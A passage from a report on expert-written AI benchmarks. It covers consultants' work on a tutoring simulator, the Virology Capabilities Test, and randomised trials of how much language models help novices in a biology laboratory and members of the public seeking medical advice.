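One consultant used the simulator for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and found the repetition tiring after two or three conversations. They picked unusual problems to stay interested and suggested speaking instead of typing. Both the tiredness and the choice of problems affect the data, because tired people give shorter answers and the routine problems that consultants skip may be the ones lecturers bring most often.

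In the workshops, a model graded the chatbot, and the experts were supposed to improve its grading criteria. They struggled to keep track of what they were judging, and several kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot instead. They understood the grader better once they saw its scores with explanations. One expert wanted the criteria in advance, to have time to connect them with real consultations, and another wanted to change the wording and see the new score immediately.

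The consultants also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One joked about the simulator "trying to take my job" while receiving "all my tips and tricks". They joined partly because they trusted colleagues at their own university, and would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. Some of FrontierMath's contributors didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the problems, so they couldn't take that into account when deciding whether to help.

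The study followed one team at one university and ended before the chatbot went into use, so it can't show whether more expert time would have made the chatbot better. The observer specialises in involving experts and may have been quicker to notice where their involvement went wrong.

### Making involvement workable

How much expert time a benchmark needs depends heavily on its tasks. Participants in the criteria study took 25 minutes per task. At that rate, one dietitian could write and revise criteria for 100 short questions in about 42 hours. ProfBench's tasks took 10 to 20 hours each. A builder with 42 hours of expert time could cover 100 everyday questions or two to four professional reports, and should decide which before recruiting anyone.

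When time is short, experts should write criteria before they see any answers, look for serious errors in a few answers, and mark a sample for checking other graders, because nobody else can do this work. Developers can handle formatting and routine marking. Short sessions with varied cases would reduce fatigue, as would letting experts talk through a case while someone else writes the criteria. An interviewer could ask about missing steps as the expert talks.

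Experts also need some preparation. They would probably learn more about a model grader by spending half an hour with a working example, changing a criterion and seeing how the score changes, than from a talk on how the grader works.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether contributions will go into training, evaluation or a released product. They also suggest licences that limit use to one organisation or to research, and authorship or other lasting credit as well as hourly pay. LegalBench and Humanity's Last Exam offered co-authorship, which is simple for a published benchmark but harder for a commercial product. Separate permissions for each use would also help, since a consultant may be happy to write marking criteria but unwilling to train a program that could replace her. The form should also cover synthetic data. InstructAI's 1,000 generated conversations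 imitate the consultants' advice, and a consultant who later withdrew her own conversations could not remove what the model had copied from them.

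## Expert-written tests compared with trials of real use

Giving people the models and seeing whether they get better results can show what experts have left out of a test. Two randomised trials published in February 2026 allow this check, one on laboratory work in biology and the other on medical advice for the public.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, led work on the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, it has 322 questions, with images, on practical problems in virology experiments. PhD-level virologists wrote and validated the questions, aiming to test know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and can't easily find by searching the web.

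The know-how measured by the Virology Capabilities Test could help a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon, so developers use the test to assess risk before they release a model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, puts the model it assesses roughly level with human experts. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1%. o3 also outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

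The scoring is strict, so an expert average of 22.1% does not necessarily mean the questions are faulty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions with four to ten statements each, where an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

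Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The expert gets the whole question right 0.78⁶, or about 23%, of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 87% of the time scores 0.87⁶, or about 43%. A nine-point difference on single statements can therefore nearly double the score.

Results also depend on the choice of questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models it compared beat the average human on a set of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. But all of them scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists when they had to write out how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure. These procedures were common published ones, so the two tests differed in subject as well as format.

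Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, also gave the virology test to novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through several biology tests over two months, with models for some tasks and only the internet for others. On the virology questions, they scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, so on this test the models gave them much of the knowledge they lacked. Their score with models was higher than the experts' average but lower than o3's score by itself.

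### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models also help novices do laboratory work. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial is a fairly direct check on whether such scores predict practical help to novices.

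All participants first had a four-hour lesson on using language models. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

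| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, models would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

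No difference on a single task was statistically significant in the full sample, though the difference for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant (80% against 63%). This is weaker evidence than the full comparison, because how well the models were helping people may have affected whether they kept attending.

Other results also suggest some benefit. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main results were in, so it is better treated as a hint.

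The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, which would have raised completion from 6.6% without models to about 12% with them.

### What virologists expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The 17 virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40% with AI models. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, expected 8% and 16%.

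The virologists' error resembles that of the high school teachers who misjudged which algebra problems pupils would find hard, although 17 virologists are too few to support firm conclusions about the profession. The virologists were wrong mainly about how many beginners would succeed at all. Their two forecasts imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply that models would make it twice as likely. Both figures are well inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial provides little evidence against them.

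### Why good answers did not produce finished experiments

One explanation is that text can't teach hands-on skill. Handling cells without contaminating them, or recognizing when they are unhealthy, is easier to learn from a demonstration. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Novices may also not know what to ask, because they first have to notice the facts that a test question would supply. The virology test's questions come with images, but 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded one. Using the models more might not have helped, since people who used them more, or uploaded more images, were no more successful at growing cells.

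Beginners also have trouble recognising wrong answers. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who could use models came to think the models were helping them less, while people who couldn't use them became more confident that models would have helped.

Some of the models' advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which seemed to show how hard the manual work was.

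But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and only some were right. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the manual stage anyway. Their analysis also covers only the group with models, so it doesn't show whether the internet group made the same mistakes less often.

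They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and handle badly written prompts better, and they think a future trial could find a larger benefit. SecureBio helped create the virology test, so it has some stake in that conclusion. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results were less optimistic. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it is committed to repeating the study.

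### Members of the public consult a chatbot

In the medical trial the comparison is more direct, because the models and the people worked on the same cases. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the trial the largest user study of language models for helping the public with medical decisions. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers described at the start.

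Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best course of action, chosen from a five-point scale that ran from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Their combined lists became the answer key.

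Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right action at most 44.2% of the time. They did no better at choosing the action than the control group, who had no chatbot and whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Unlike in the laboratory trial, a small sample can't explain this result.

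### Where the medical information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much of the loss came before the model made a good suggestion and how much came after.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
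| In the participant's final answer | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |

The average loss was about 26 percentage points before anyone in the conversation mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer, so getting the model to say something useful was less than half of the problem.

The earlier loss came partly from what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important information, though in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

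The later loss came from how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. The scoring slightly exaggerates this loss, because a longer list has more chances to include a relevant condition.

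Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They took 236 multiple-choice questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

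They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and struggled with different scenarios. The simulation only weakly predicted people's results on choosing a course of action. Benchmarks such as VERA-MH, in which a model plays the suicidal user, could have the same problem. Clinicians can agree closely on how a chatbot treated a simulated user without knowing whether a real user would have behaved that way.

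The trial also has limits. Participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so someone with a real and frightening headache might have tried harder or described it better. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Newer models may well be better at asking for missing symptoms, a skill that HealthBench tests. That would help users who leave out symptoms but do little for those who don't follow a good suggestion.

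### Tests as measures of knowledge and as warnings

Defenders of expert-written tests can argue that the tests measure what a model knows, and that neither trial shows they do this badly. Bean and colleagues accept that benchmarks may measure the medical information stored in a model. The scores become a problem when a developer uses them to claim that patients will be better off, or when a government uses them to estimate how many people could now carry out dangerous work.

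The creators of the virology test argue that expert-level troubleshooting of methods that could cause harm is itself a dangerous capability. On this view, the test doesn't need to predict what an untrained person will achieve in eight weeks. Such troubleshooting could still matter for a trained biologist stuck on one step, and the trial included no such people.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also dispute the idea that a lack of hands-on skill reliably stops novices. They and their SecureBio colleagues place laboratory know-how on a scale from manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, to diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years to learn. If models can provide the expert judgement, novices may soon be able to pick up the remaining skills through practice.

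The trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. But only about 6% of all participants had completed the three core tasks after 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, so a job can be hard even when the individual skills it requires are easy.

The case for using the tests as early warnings is stronger. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors notes that developers could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out serious risk, because models did worse than experts. A low score can still serve this purpose, since a model that fails the experts' questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through the whole procedure. But the trial weakens the inference from a high score to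 what people can do with the model's help.

Most leading models now outscore the experts on virology tests, so the results are seldom reassuring, but they can still show whether a new model differs much from the last one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) used its benchmarks to make this comparison and found OpenAI's newest flagship highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

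### What a trial can reveal about a test's content

A disappointing trial doesn't by itself mean a test has low content validity. Hong and colleagues' main result could have come from content missing from the test, from obstacles that no model could remove, or from having only nine successes to compare. To find any missing content, researchers need a record of what happened between the model's advice and the outcome.

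The notebooks show that many people in the DNA task went wrong when choosing materials, before they had a failed experiment to troubleshoot. A test made up of troubleshooting questions can miss that step even if it covers troubleshooting well. The medical conversations suggest two other omissions: getting the relevant facts from a person who doesn't know which ones matter, and presenting the answer so that the person acts on it. A multiple-choice question supplies the relevant facts, as GDPval's detailed prompts do, and never requires the model to get a person to act on its answer.

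However, neither trial can show how closely test scores correlate with outcomes. That would require many models with different scores, each used by a separate group of people. In the laboratory trial, participants switched freely between models. The medical trial gave each of its three models to a separate group. GPT-4o chose the right action by itself 64.7% of the time, against 48.8% for Llama 3, but GPT-4o's users had no clear advantage. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

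### Why few benchmarks have been through this

A trial of real use can cost less than an expert-written test. The METR article puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million. It estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. A benchmark is cheap to run again on the next model, but it becomes much less useful for ruling out risk once models outscore the experts.

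Time and staff are harder to find. Four people spent more than a year on the trial, and four leading models came out while it was running. A developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. mivision (2026) reported that Adam Mahdi, the medical trial's senior author, compared the testing he wants with clinical trials for new drugs. The comparison is a fair argument for testing on people, but a model, unlike a drug, may have been replaced twice by the time its trial ends.

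METR's author therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited. He accepts that this would be too slow for a model whose release nobody can reverse, such as one with public weights.

In some fields, a trial would be difficult even with ample funding. To find out whether a chatbot helps suicidal people, researchers would have to let people in danger talk to systems that might fail them. A trial of contract drafting could miss serious mistakes, because a badly drafted contract may do no harm until a dispute years later. The laboratory trial was possible because its organisers could use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, and the medical trial was possible because healthy people could pretend to be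 ill.

Benchmark builders who can't run a trial could reuse records from earlier trials. Beginners' real messages, with their missing facts and wrong terms, would make more realistic test items than an expert's tidy question, and experts could mark new models' replies to them. But the person in the record can't respond to the new reply, so this method could measure the first loss in the medical trial but not the second.
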